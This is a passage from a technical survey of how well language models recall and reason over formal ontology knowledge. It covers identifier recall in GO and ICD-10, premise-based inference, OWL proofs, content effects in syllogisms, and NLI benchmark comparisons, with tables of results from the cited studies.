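The F1 of 0.095 for disjointness is hard to interpret because ontology developers rarely write down which classes are disjoint. The Music Ontology has 60 classes, but it contains disjointness axioms for only two of the 1,770 possible pairs. A model that listed a hundred truly disjoint pairs would therefore have a precision of at most 2%. SAREF, an ontology of smart appliances, has no disjointness axioms, so every pair a model lists as disjoint counts as wrong.

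Recall doesn't have this problem, since it covers only declared pairs, but it is also very low, at 0.082. This may be partly because models stop long before they have listed every disjointness axiom. Even the Pizza ontology, a teaching example, has nearly 400.

Asking models whether a given pair of classes is disjoint would show more about what they know. OntoURL includes some multiple-choice questions on disjointness, but Zhang and colleagues report a single score for these and the subclass questions. The results therefore show that models don't reproduce the disjointness statements in the ontologies, but not whether they lack this knowledge.

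### Identifiers

Ontologies give each concept a code, so that databases can refer to it without depending on its name. In the Gene Ontology, for example, the code for "kidney development" is GO:0001822. Nobody can work out the number from the name, so a model that gives the right code has almost certainly seen the two together. Asking for codes therefore avoids a problem with subsumption questions, which a model can sometimes answer from the names alone.

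*Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, 2024) tested whether four models could give the codes of concepts in GO, Uberon (an anatomy ontology), ICD-10 and Wikidata. The table shows the percentage of codes the models got exactly right.

| Source | Concepts tested | Pythia 12B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | 11,494 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 24.9 | 37.5 |
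| GO | 42,854 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 12.7 |
| Uberon | 15,543 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Wikidata | 30,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The models answered even when they had not learned the code. Pythia gave only 30 different codes for the 15,543 Uberon concepts. Nonexistent codes made up 30% of GPT-4's wrong answers on ICD-10 and 8% on GO. The rest of its wrong GO answers were real codes for other concepts, so checking that a code exists would catch few of them.

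GPT-4's mistakes on GO were not random, however. Bombieri and colleagues compared the name in each question with the name of the wrong code the model gave, dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both names. "Heart valve morphogenesis" and "heart trabecula morphogenesis" share two of four words, which gives 0.5. The average for GPT-4's mistakes was 0.34 on GO but only 0.01 on ICD-10.

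A model may also answer wrongly because the prompt failed to bring out a code it holds, as may have happened with RoBERTa. This seems unlikely for the rarest GO concepts. Bombieri and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 in five languages and at eleven levels of output randomness, and it never gave the right code for the 20 concepts they sampled from the least common group.

Somewhat newer models had the same difficulty. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), which describes signs and symptoms of disease, and on the part of GO that covers cell components. GPT-4o got 8.8% of the HPO codes and 17.8% of the GO codes right, and Llama's scores were within about a percentage point of GPT-4o's.

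*MetaHarmonizer* (2026) reports a related test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from late 2025, had to match terms to entries in the biomedical ontology EFO. From memory, it found the right entry for 54.9% of the terms, and 34.5% of its answers were hallucinated. When the prompt contained all 17,638 names in the ontology, hallucinations fell to 6.0%, but accuracy rose only to 63.7% because the model still often chose a real but incorrect entry.

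### Frequency or formality?

Many of these results could arise because models lack knowledge that rarely appears in text, whether or not it is formal. Identifiers provide the best evidence for this, because they are all equally formal but people write some far more often than others.

Bombieri and colleagues counted the web pages that contain both a concept's name and its code, then sorted the concepts into 50 groups from rarest to most common. For GPT-4, the rank correlation between a group's frequency and its accuracy was 0.98 on GO and 0.92 on ICD-10, where 1 means the two orders match perfectly. GPT-4 got every code right in some of the most common GO groups. Because group averages hide differences between individual concepts, frequency predicts single answers less well than it predicts group accuracy.

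Bombieri and colleagues conclude from this pattern that the models learned the codes at least partly from texts that mention the concepts, other than copies of the ontology. A copy lists every concept with its code, common or rare, so models that had learned mainly from copies should know rare codes about as well as common ones.

Hier and colleagues used nine features of each term, including its frequency, the length of its name and its depth in the hierarchy, to predict whether a model would give the right code. For GPT-4o on HPO, their predictions ranked a term that the model got right above one it got wrong about 95% of the time. How often people had used the code was among the strongest predictors in both ontologies, while length and depth added little. About 40% of the HPO terms and 54% of the GO terms had never been used to annotate a disease or a protein, respectively. The models got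 only 0.3% of these HPO terms and 0.4% of these GO terms right, which implies that they got about 15% of the other HPO terms and 36–39% of the other GO terms right.

The same data show that the codes themselves have to be frequent, not just the names of the terms. In PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical articles, the name of an HPO term appears about 31,000 times on average and its code 1.1 times. For GO, the averages are about 4,000 and 9.9. The models did about twice as well on GO, even though its names are rarer. Frequent mentions of tremor or ataxia in the training text evidently don't help a model with their codes, which it can learn only from texts that include them.

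For class hierarchies, the evidence is less direct but supports the same conclusion. Llama 3 8B scored 78.8% on Schema.org, a formal vocabulary, and 78.9% on Amazon's taxonomy, which simply organizes products in a shop. It never answered "I don't know" about either. The large differences are between familiar and specialist subjects. Similarly, the models in the study by Bakker and colleagues did best on FOAF, a widely used ontology of people and their connections, with an F1 of 0.642 for subclass axioms. They did worst overall on an ontology of European railways. However, FOAF also appears in many papers, so models may have seen its axioms as well as its vocabulary.

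But frequency can't be the whole explanation. Species names are rarer than the names of most larger groups, yet models did best at the species level because the names contain the answer. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *From memorization to generalization*, found something similar with genes, which have both a meaningful symbol and an arbitrary code. The gene called "tumor protein p53" has the symbol TP53 and the code HGNC:11998. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 600 pairs of each kind and tested it on 600 others. Training improved its answers for unseen genes only when it had to match names and symbols. With the arbitrary codes of genes, GO and HPO, it memorised some training pairs but learned little that carried over to new ones. A model can therefore supply rare or unseen formal knowledge if the names follow a pattern, but has to rely on memory if they don't.

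The differences between axiom types are the strongest reason to think that the kind of knowledge also matters. Bakker and colleagues took all five types from the same nine ontologies, so the subjects were equally familiar, yet F1 ranged from 0.359 for subclass axioms to 0.030 for ranges. Frequency could still explain this if people often write that a violinist is a musician but seldom write that only a musician can be a member of an orchestra. So could the scoring, or the way ontology authors choose domains and ranges. To separate these explanations, researchers could select subclass and range axioms whose terms appear together equally often in text, then test each with a multiple-choice question whose wrong options are equally close. If scores were still lower on the range questions, frequency could not be the reason.

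## Can models reason correctly when the formal knowledge is given to them?

When the relevant axioms are in the prompt, good recent models draw most simple inferences correctly. They do worse when an inference combines classes with relations, or when many irrelevant axioms surround the relevant ones. A model's beliefs about the world also interfere with its inferences, though much less if it works through the problem before answering.

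### Telling a missing fact from a failed inference

If a model wrongly denies that a testa is a seed, the answer alone doesn't show why. The model may not know that a testa is a seed coat. Or it may know this, and also that the ontology counts a seed coat as a kind of seed, but fail to combine the two facts.

An experimenter can test whether a model reasons correctly from given facts by putting both facts in the prompt. A wrong answer means the inference failed, but a right answer may come from reasoning or from remembering the conclusion. Replacing "testa" with an invented word such as "wumpus" rules out memory, because no text defines the word. To test inference from remembered facts, the experimenter first checks that the model knows a fact, then leaves it out of the prompt and asks a question that depends on it.

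### Stated, remembered and absent premises

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used all of these methods in *Do PLMs Know and Understand Ontological Knowledge?* ("PLMs" are pretrained language models). They built their questions from the 783 classes of DBpedia and 50 relations that DBpedia shares with Wikidata.

Five tasks tested memory. BERT and RoBERTa filled a gap, as in "Person is a ___", by ranking all the classes or relations. ChatGPT came out late in the project and took a shorter test with 20 options per question. The table shows the percentage of top answers that were correct. "Commonest answer" is the score for always giving the most frequent answer in the ten training examples. The BERT results are for the smaller, lower-case version.

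| Memory task | Example | Commonest answer | BERT, handwritten prompt | BERT, trained prompt | BERT, 20 options | ChatGPT, 20 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of a thing | Lionel Messi is a person | 15.4 | 21.2 | 24.8 | 42.6 | 70.2 |
| Superclass | a person is an animal | 8.1 | 15.1 | 37.9 | 52.4 | 83.6 |
| Broader relation | "member of sports team" implies "member of" | 25.6 | 20.5 | 38.5 | 38.5 | 71.8 |
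| Domain | only a person can be a member of a sports team | 43.3 | 43.3 | 40.0 | 70.0 | 86.7 |
| Range | only a sports team can have such members | 10.7 | 42.9 | 57.1 | 82.1 | 82.1 |

As in the study by Zhong and colleagues, trained prompts usually did better than handwritten ones. They more than doubled BERT's score on superclasses and raised RoBERTa-large's from 9.0% to 22.8%. The domain and range scores are less reliable because they come from only 30 and 28 questions, respectively.

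The reasoning test uses six rules from RDFS, a simpler language than OWL for describing classes and relations. Each rule derives a conclusion from two premises. One is a general fact of the kind tested in the memory tasks, and the other links that fact to something with an invented name. For example, given that X is a person and that a person is an animal, the model should conclude that X is an animal.

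For BERT and RoBERTa, the invented names were meaningless artificial vectors close to the vector for the gap. For ChatGPT, they were the letters X and Y. In the table, r, s and t are relations, and the last three columns show ChatGPT's accuracy in percent when the general fact was absent, remembered or stated.

| General fact | Linking premise | Conclusion | Absent | Remembered | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
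| the domain of r is C | x r y | x is a C | 25.0 | 76.9 | 100.0 |
| the range of r is C | x r y | y is a C | 16.7 | 86.4 | 96.4 |
| s implies t | r implies s | r implies t | 0.0 | 71.5 | 94.9 |
| r implies s | x r y | x s y | 0.0 | 77.7 | 96.9 |
| C ⊑ D | x is a C | x is a D | 19.0 | 91.9 | 97.4 |
| D ⊑ E | C ⊑ D | C ⊑ E | 20.8 | 92.4 | 97.0 |
| Average | | | 13.5 | 82.8 | 97.1 |

A fact counts as "remembered" if ChatGPT had picked the right answer in the memory test, and as "absent" if it had picked a wrong one. Neither kind was stated in the prompt. The linking premise was always stated, because ChatGPT gave no valid answers about X without it. BERT and RoBERTa were tested on all nine combinations, with each premise stated, remembered or absent. For them, "remembered" covers the half of the facts on which they had done better, including some on which they had still done poorly.

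ChatGPT's average accuracy fell from 97.1% when it was given the general fact to 82.8% when it had to rely on memory. The drop was about five points for the two rules about classes and 10 to 23 points for the four about relations. BERT and RoBERTa ranked the right answer higher when they had memorized a premise than when it was absent, but they were still far from perfect.

These figures allow a rough division of ChatGPT's errors. In the memory test it knew 83.6% of superclasses. If the same share holds for the last rule in the table, its accuracy without the general fact in the prompt would be

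0.836 × 92.4% + 0.164 × 20.8% ≈ 80.7%

About 13 of the 19.3 points of error come from facts the model lacked, and about six come from facts it had but failed to use. Stating the fact reduces the error to three points.

Even those three points may overstate its reasoning ability. A prompt stating that a person is an animal contains the answer "animal", so a model could pick that option just because the word appears in the prompt. Wu and colleagues raise this doubt about BERT. They found that it often did worse when the prompt expressed the right relation in different words. The result for remembered facts is better evidence of inference, because in that case the prompt does not contain the answer.

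ChatGPT had to remember only one of the two premises, but Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, studied the harder case in which a model has seen both premises only in training. They trained BERT from scratch on triples of artificial names, so they knew which facts it had seen. With one premise, BERT often inferred the missing fact, with a precision of 80.5% for implications (if an animal is a mammal, it has hair) and 98.4% for symmetric relations (if Barack is married to Michelle, she is married to him). With two premises, precision was 0.01% (if a leopard is faster than a sheep and a sheep is faster than a snail, a leopard is faster than a snail). BERT learned to combine two premises after Kassner and colleagues added facts that gave it more context.

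BERT's good result for symmetry was misleading, because the model had come to treat practically every relation as symmetric. A model that does this could not tell C ⊑ D from D ⊑ C, and OntoLAMA would not detect the mistake.

### Proofs from OWL axioms

Reasoning over real ontologies takes more than single steps. Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026), in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, gave models a conclusion and a list of axioms and asked for a proof. A proof exposes faulty reasoning that a correct guess of "yes" would hide.

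The correct answers rest on the idea of a *justification*, a smallest sufficient set of axioms. If an ontology O entails a conclusion α, then a set J of its axioms is a justification for α when J entails α and no smaller set within J does. One of their examples has three axioms:

1. A ⊑ ∃r.B
2. B ⊑ B₁
3. ∃r.B₁ ⊑ A₁

They entail A ⊑ A₁. To see why, let A be influenza, r "has cause", B influenza virus, B₁ virus and A₁ viral disease. Every case of influenza has some influenza virus as its cause, and every influenza virus is a virus, so every case has some virus as its cause:

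A ⊑ ∃r.B₁

By the third axiom, anything caused by a virus is a viral disease, so influenza is one. Each axiom is necessary. Without the second, for instance, influenza viruses might not be viruses, and the third axiom would not apply.

This proof is harder than it looks in the hierarchy, where A₁ is directly above A with no named concept between them. In a plain chain such as A ⊑ A₁ ⊑ A₂ ⊑ A₃, the number of axioms equals the number of steps up the hierarchy. Yang and colleagues call a case complex if its justification has more axioms than steps.

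The study used 350 conclusions from SNOMED CT, a large ontology of clinical terms, and 70 each from FoodOn and GO-Plus, an extended Gene Ontology. Each prompt contained a justification mixed with an equal number of irrelevant axioms. The model had to pick out the relevant axioms (extraction), cut each down to the part the proof uses (simplification), and write the steps (derivation). For example, simplification might shorten C ⊑ B ⊓ H to C ⊑ B.

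For extraction, the score is the number of axioms in both the model's list and the justification, divided by the number in either. For the other tasks, it is the share of answers that are entirely correct. The table gives percentages for prompts that included a list of inference rules. All scores except those for format count only answers in the required format.

| Model | SNOMED CT: correct format | Extraction | Simplification | Derivation | GO-Plus: derivation | FoodOn: derivation |
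|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 83.4 | 99.2 | 91.8 | 93.5 | 98.1 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.7 | 95.9 | 69.5 | 72.1 | 92.5 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.6 | 86.9 | 67.2 | 51.6 | 79.0 | 66.7 |
| Magistral Small | 33.7 | 84.8 | 38.6 | 32.7 | 44.1 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 58.9 | 68.2 | 34.6 | 14.0 | 26.2 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 8B | 15.7 | 52.6 | 40.5 | 8.3 | 11.8 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 32B | 97.4 | 42.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 17.3 | 11.6 |
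| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.7 | 39.8 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 11.8 | 21.2 |

Results vary enormously between models, and size does not explain the differences. Qwen2.5-32B wrote almost every answer in the right format but very few correct proofs. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, was close to perfect on the GO-Plus ontology and got every extraction right there.

The two best models did consistently well on plain chains, including long ones, but even they were much less reliable on complex cases, where deriving a link across a short distance in the hierarchy took many axioms. Consistent with this, Qwen3-32B's derivation score was about 20 points lower on SNOMED CT, which has more complicated axioms, than on GO-Plus and FoodOn, where most axioms link two named concepts.

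### Formal notation or English

Yang and colleagues conclude that logical complexity matters more than whether the axioms are in formal notation or English. When they replaced the formulas in SNOMED CT with English sentences, o4-mini's extraction score fell from 99.5% to 96.0%, and the share of correctly formatted answers fell from 92.0% to 84.0%. Doubling the model's output length limit hardly helped. The conclusion rests on this one model. It also rests only on extraction, the easiest of the three tasks, because they could not automatically check simplification and derivation in English.

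Notation matters more for weaker models. *Are you Talking Logic to Me?* (Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on judging whether conclusions followed from premises written in English or in one of several formal languages. After training on a small set of such problems, Flan-T5-large, a Google model from 2022, scored an F1 of 0.688 in English and 0.278 in standard first-order logic. An even smaller version did best in formal notations, so English is not always easier.

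### Irrelevant and missing axioms

SNOMED CT has more than 350,000 axioms, too many to put in a prompt, so in practice someone has to select a subset, which will include irrelevant axioms. To imitate this, Yang and colleagues added axioms that were similar in meaning to the conclusion but belonged to none of its justifications. The table shows o4-mini's results on SNOMED CT without inference rules or examples in the prompt. The last column is derivation multiplied by format, which gives the share of all questions with a usable and fully correct derivation.

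| Irrelevant axioms per relevant one | Correct format | Extraction | Derivation | Derivation, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0 | 99.5 | 80.3 | 73.9 |
| 5 | 80.6 | 95.5 | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| 10 | 78.3 | 87.7 | 64.3 | 50.3 |
| 20 | 61.7 | 79.0 | 56.0 | 34.6 |

Yang and colleagues report a drop of up to 47% from irrelevant axioms. This is the relative fall in extraction, from 91.5% to 48.7%, after the same adjustment for format. By that measure, derivation fell further, by 53%. Much of both falls comes from answers in the wrong format, which may still be logically sound.

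Yang and colleagues also removed one to four axioms from each justification and asked the model whether the rest were enough to prove the conclusion. The model did this well, with an F1 of about 0.93 however many were missing. But its score for picking out the remaining relevant axioms fell by up to 38% as more were removed. No proof exists in these cases, so the model has to guess which axioms would have been useful if the others had been there, which makes the drop not quite a failure of deduction.

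### When belief interferes with logic

The concepts in an ontology have familiar names, and a model may judge a conclusion by whether it sounds true. Psychologists have long observed this *content effect* in people, usually with syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises about classes. The following example comes from a 2026 contest at SemEval, an annual workshop on language technology, here in simpler wording:

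- Not all canines are fish.
- No fish are mammals.
- Therefore, all canines are mammals.

The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, wrote 1,280 syllogisms about hierarchies such as labradors, dogs and canines. They gave each logical form both true and false conclusions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from two models when they answered directly and when they reasoned step by step first.

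| Syllogism | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |

To measure the content effect, Bertolazzi and colleagues average two differences: how much better a model does on valid syllogisms when the conclusion is true, and on invalid ones when it is false. For Qwen2.5-32B's direct answers this gives

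((100.0 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)) / 2 ≈ 35 points

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect to about 10 points, and for Qwen3-14B from 21 to about one.

The bias also appears in the models' internal vectors. Bertolazzi and colleagues found one direction that separates "valid" from "invalid" answers and a similar one that separates "true" from "false". Pushing the vectors towards "true" made the model more likely to call an argument valid. Models whose two directions were more similar also had larger content effects.

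*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that, in both people and models, belief had only a small effect on easy NLI questions, where accuracy was high, but a large effect on syllogisms. So belief could widen a gap between NLI and formal tasks even for a model with all the relevant facts.

Results from the SemEval contest suggest that the best models have largely overcome the problem, at least with syllogisms. In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged 98.4% of the English test syllogisms correctly, with a content effect of 2.13 on the contest's similar 100-point scale. Even that may be chance. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, worked out that an unbiased model with accuracy a would show an average effect of about

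200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

where N is the number of syllogisms in each of the four groups. With about 48 per group and an accuracy of 98%, that is 2.3. By their analysis, only four entries for the English task had an effect larger than chance would explain.

However, many entries used a program to make the final judgement, so the results don't show that language models in general are free of bias. Kartáč and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3 4B, which scored 84.2% with a content effect of 14.7 when it judged the syllogisms by itself. When it judged them after they were translated into logical formulas, accuracy fell to 79.2% and the content effect rose to 20.2. The formulas kept names such as "computer", so formal notation did not remove the source of the bias. When a theorem prover judged the formulas instead, accuracy rose to 95.8%. Muhamad and colleagues reached 100% by having Gemini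 rewrite each syllogism in a standard form and a simple program determine the answer from it.

Reasoning step by step does not always help. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that write out steps that look logical to justify the conclusion that sounds right. The benchmark *DERELAB* (August 2026) tests whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence contradicts it. Nearly all the models showed confirmation bias, though the bias was weaker for properties inherited through a hierarchy than for general rules that have exceptions. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B.

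Models trained to reason at length can also make the opposite error. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) found that such models were almost perfect where formal logic and everyday judgement agree, but often followed the logic where the two differ. For example, the models accepted that because 2 + 2 is not 5, "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside". Most people would reject this, but an ontology needs the same rule. A concept with no instances falls under every other concept, because the empty set is a subset of every set. A preference for formal rules is therefore an advantage in subsumption inference and may be a disadvantage in NLI.

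### Invented concepts

Invented names remove the influence of both prior knowledge and prior belief. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a test that generates small ontologies about wumpuses, dumpuses and other imaginary creatures. In one question, Alex is a zumpus, and the model has to decide whether it is true or false that Alex is hot. Four subclass axioms lead from zumpus to dumpus, and another axiom is that no dumpus is hot, so the answer is "false".

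InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, reasoned correctly as far as dumpus. It then used the axiom that dumpuses are vumpuses instead of the one about heat. When that chain of axioms ended, it made up an axiom to continue, returned to zumpus and concluded that Alex is feisty, which is true but doesn't answer the question. The model could apply axioms correctly and still fail by choosing the wrong one, which may also partly explain why irrelevant axioms do so much harm in OWL proofs.

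Invented names can also make a task harder. *How to think step-by-step* (2024) reports that Llama 2 7B solved 52.5% of PrOntoQA questions with false statements about real kinds of things, but only 35.9% of questions about invented kinds. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right. A small model may have trouble keeping unfamiliar names apart, so a mistake on these questions is not necessarily a mistake in logic.

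Training can help a model disregard the names in a syllogism. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on syllogisms with abstract placeholders instead of real things. It scored 96.3% in the SemEval contest, and its content effect was 2.15, about what chance would produce.

### How much of the difficulty remains

Models have little difficulty reasoning over plain hierarchies when the axioms are in the prompt. ChatGPT already made few mistakes on single steps in 2023, and o4-mini could prove long chains. When a capable model gets a simple subsumption wrong, it is therefore more likely to lack the knowledge or fail to recall it than to reason incorrectly.

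Supplying the facts removes less of the difficulty when the concepts are complex. With inference rules in the prompt and few irrelevant axioms, o4-mini gave a usable and fully correct derivation for about 78% of the SNOMED CT conclusions. The 22% failure rate overstates how often it made logical errors, because it includes answers in the wrong format and because a proof requires more than a yes-or-no answer does. Still, some formal questions clearly remain hard even when the facts are supplied. Models also did poorly on OntoURL's true-or-false questions, which mainly test logic.

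For a more exact answer, researchers could ask a current model about the same SNOMED CT conclusions with no axioms, with only the justification, and with irrelevant axioms added. The improvement from the first condition to the second would measure how much missing or unrecalled knowledge reduces accuracy, and the remaining errors would measure failed inference. Repeating the test with invented names would show how much the model still relied on memory or belief.

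## How do entailment scores compare with scores on questions checked by a logic reasoner?

Large generative models mostly score higher on ordinary NLI tests than on ontology questions whose answers a reasoner has checked. After a correction for guessing, GPT-4o scores about 72% on MNLI and 45% on questions from the Disease Ontology. The two figures are hard to compare because people dispute the official answers to some NLI questions, and about half of the answers labeled wrong in the Disease Ontology questions are true.

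### NLI scores of generative models

In 2024, Madaan and colleagues tested six base models from Meta and Mistral, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Without examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on four of the five NLI benchmarks. One example helped a great deal, but more than about ten added little. With examples, the best models reached 80% to 90% on some benchmarks, but none got above 70% on ANLI (Adversarial NLI). Annotators wrote ANLI's hypotheses to fool strong models, with a stronger model in each of three rounds. Madaan and colleagues used the third round.

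The poor scores without examples probably reflect the type of model. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026), the base version of the small model Qwen3-4B scored 54.5% on SNLI, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 90.8% with the same prompt.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) gives zero-shot scores for eight large models. The table's figures are percentages, and its ANLI column averages the three rounds. RTE is a two-answer test from the contests that preceded SNLI. The last two columns cover questions that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made from text published after 1 September 2026, so that no model could have seen them. One set imitates MNLI, and the other avoids the best-known clues in MNLI's hypotheses, such as negation in contradictions.

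| Model | MNLI | RTE | ANLI | New, MNLI style | New, without clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 91.3 | 75.2 | 100.0 | 97.3 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 90.6 | 61.6 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 87.0 | 51.4 | 98.2 | 94.6 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 80.9 | 55.6 | 98.8 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 80.1 | 71.4 | 98.2 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 88.5 | 57.7 | 99.4 | 96.6 |
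| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 85.6 | 63.6 | 98.2 | 93.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 88.8 | 77.9 | 98.2 | 93.9 |

MNLI no longer separates strong models from weak ones. OLMo 3 7B matches Qwen3.8-27B on MNLI but is 24 points behind on ANLI. After training on MNLI, RoBERTa-base scores 87.8%, higher than five of the eight large models. Some low MNLI scores have little to do with inference. Muse Glimmer 30B favours one label regardless of the question, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one label to 52% of the MNLI questions, although the sample had equal numbers of each of the three labels.

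Grok 4.7 was the only one of the eight models that reasoned before answering. It did best on ANLI and second worst on MNLI, though on only 400 questions from each task. It may have ranked low on MNLI because it applied a stricter standard than the annotators did, since Ozeki and colleagues found that reasoning models often follow formal logic where everyday judgement differs. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that training models to reason towards checkable answers made them worse at predicting how annotators would disagree.

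ANLI's third round is still difficult for smaller models. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) tested six open, instruction-tuned models with up to 30 billion parameters. Without examples, the models' F1, averaged over the three labels, ranged from 45.5% to 61.5%. The best choice of examples added only 2.4 to 6.8 points, so these models depend on examples much less than the base models of 2024 did.

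### Clues, memory and unfamiliar subjects

Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, argues that models succeed at NLI mostly by recognising patterns, and that they do worse when the questions differ from those they were trained on. Most of the evidence comes from BERT. The most recent experiment cited used sentence pairs from computer science papers. Llama 2, the better of two large models, reached an F1 of 51.8%, compared with 89.3% for experts and 79.8% for non-experts.

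For newer models, the argument is only partly right. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from the questions, which earlier work had shown makes many of them difficult or impossible for people to label. GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 26% on ANLI, whose design leaves fewer clues in the hypotheses. So models can get many MNLI questions right without understanding them. But all eight models scored at least 93% on new, intact questions that lacked the usual clues, so they can also make the inference without those clues. Those questions came from Wikipedia and don't test specialist subjects. *LOGicalThought* (2025) reports high accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 on NLI questions about contracts and biomedicine, and suggests that such tests may no longer be hard enough.

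Memorization is harder to rule out. According to *MorphNLI* (2025), GPT models are known to have seen MNLI's development set in training, and GPT-4o scored 81.5% on that set. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked whether models scored higher on damaged questions when the source text appears in a public collection of training data. They found no such link in the four open models they could test this way.

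### Questions on which people disagree

Madaan and colleagues used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each question, to show how ambiguous the MNLI errors were. In one question, the premise is "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit" and the hypothesis is "Annexing Cuba is a great idea." The official label is contradiction, which 69 people chose. The other 31 chose neutral. Llama 3.1 405B also chose neutral, so its answer was marked wrong.

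The official label is sometimes not the most popular one. For example, "Sorry but that's how it is" is officially labeled a contradiction of "This is how things are and there are no apologies about it." Of the 100 people, 40 agreed with that label, but 48 chose entailment. When Madaan and colleagues replaced each official label with the most common choice of the 100, 32% of the labels on ChaosNLI's MNLI questions changed. Llama 3.1 405B's score on the full set of those questions rose from 64.0% to 69.7%, and the 70B version's rose from 57.7% to 67.5%.

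These figures don't apply to MNLI as a whole, because the makers of ChaosNLI deliberately chose ambiguous questions (*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026). Some disagreements also come from annotators' mistakes rather than differences in interpretation. The VariErr project used a second round of checking to separate the two on 500 of the MNLI questions (*How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, 2026). *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reviews the case for keeping real differences of opinion in the data instead of recording only the majority answer.

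The new questions in the table give some idea of how models score without disputed labels. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept a question only if every volunteer who labelled it agreed with the intended answer, though most of the new questions had only one annotator. GPT-4o scored 98.2% on the new MNLI-style questions, compared with 81.5% on MNLI. Disputed labels probably account for much of that difference, but not all of it. Two language models wrote the new hypotheses, the filter will have removed some questions that were merely hard, and the scores on the new questions include a correction for favouring one label.

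Ontology questions have official answers too, but the tests' makers have not measured how many experts would agree with them. Some of a model's errors on these questions could therefore also be cases where experts would disagree about the answer.

### Distractors checked by a reasoner

Vaidya and colleagues wanted questions in which a reasoner had checked the wrong answers as well as the right one. OntoLAMA's negatives rest on assumed disjointness, and OntoURL's distractors are related classes that no one has verified. Their program starts from an axiom A ⊑ C, where A is a named concept and C is a complex concept that becomes the right answer. One example comes from PMDco, an ontology of materials science:

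GrainBoundary ⊑ =2 memberOf.(Crystal ⊓ ∃hasRelationalQuality.AngleOfMisalignment)

The sign =2 means "exactly two". Vaidya and colleagues read the axiom to mean that a grain boundary has exactly two members, each a crystal with some angle of misalignment.

The program makes a distractor C′ by changing one thing in C. It can replace a named class with a broader class, a narrower one, a sibling (or a class below a sibling), or a class that the ontology declares disjoint from it. It can also raise or lower a number by one, turn "exactly two" or "at least two" into "some", or turn "some" into "exactly one". None of these changes makes the expression longer or shorter in logical terms, so a model can't pick out the right answer by its structure.

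A reasoner then sorts the results into categories. The last three columns of the table show each category's percentage of the distractors.

| Category | What the reasoner finds | A grain boundary has … | Pizza | PMDco | DOID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | nothing can be both A and C′ | exactly one such crystal | 43.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Weakening | A ⊑ C′ follows, and C′ is broader than C | some such crystal | 35.1 | 36.8 | 52.3 |
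| Non-entailed but satisfiable | A ⊑ C′ doesn't follow, but an A could be a C′ | exactly two such alloy crystals | 20.2 | 61.4 | 45.7 |
| Incomparable | A ⊑ C′ follows, but C and C′ describe different features | a polycrystal that it is part of | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The incomparable example assumes that the ontology entails it. The program discards any C′ that is equivalent to C, or narrower than C but still true of A, because those would also be right answers.

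Contradictions are rare outside the Pizza ontology because the other ontologies have few disjointness declarations for their size. Pizza has 77 for 85 classes, while DOID has only 26 for almost 10,000.

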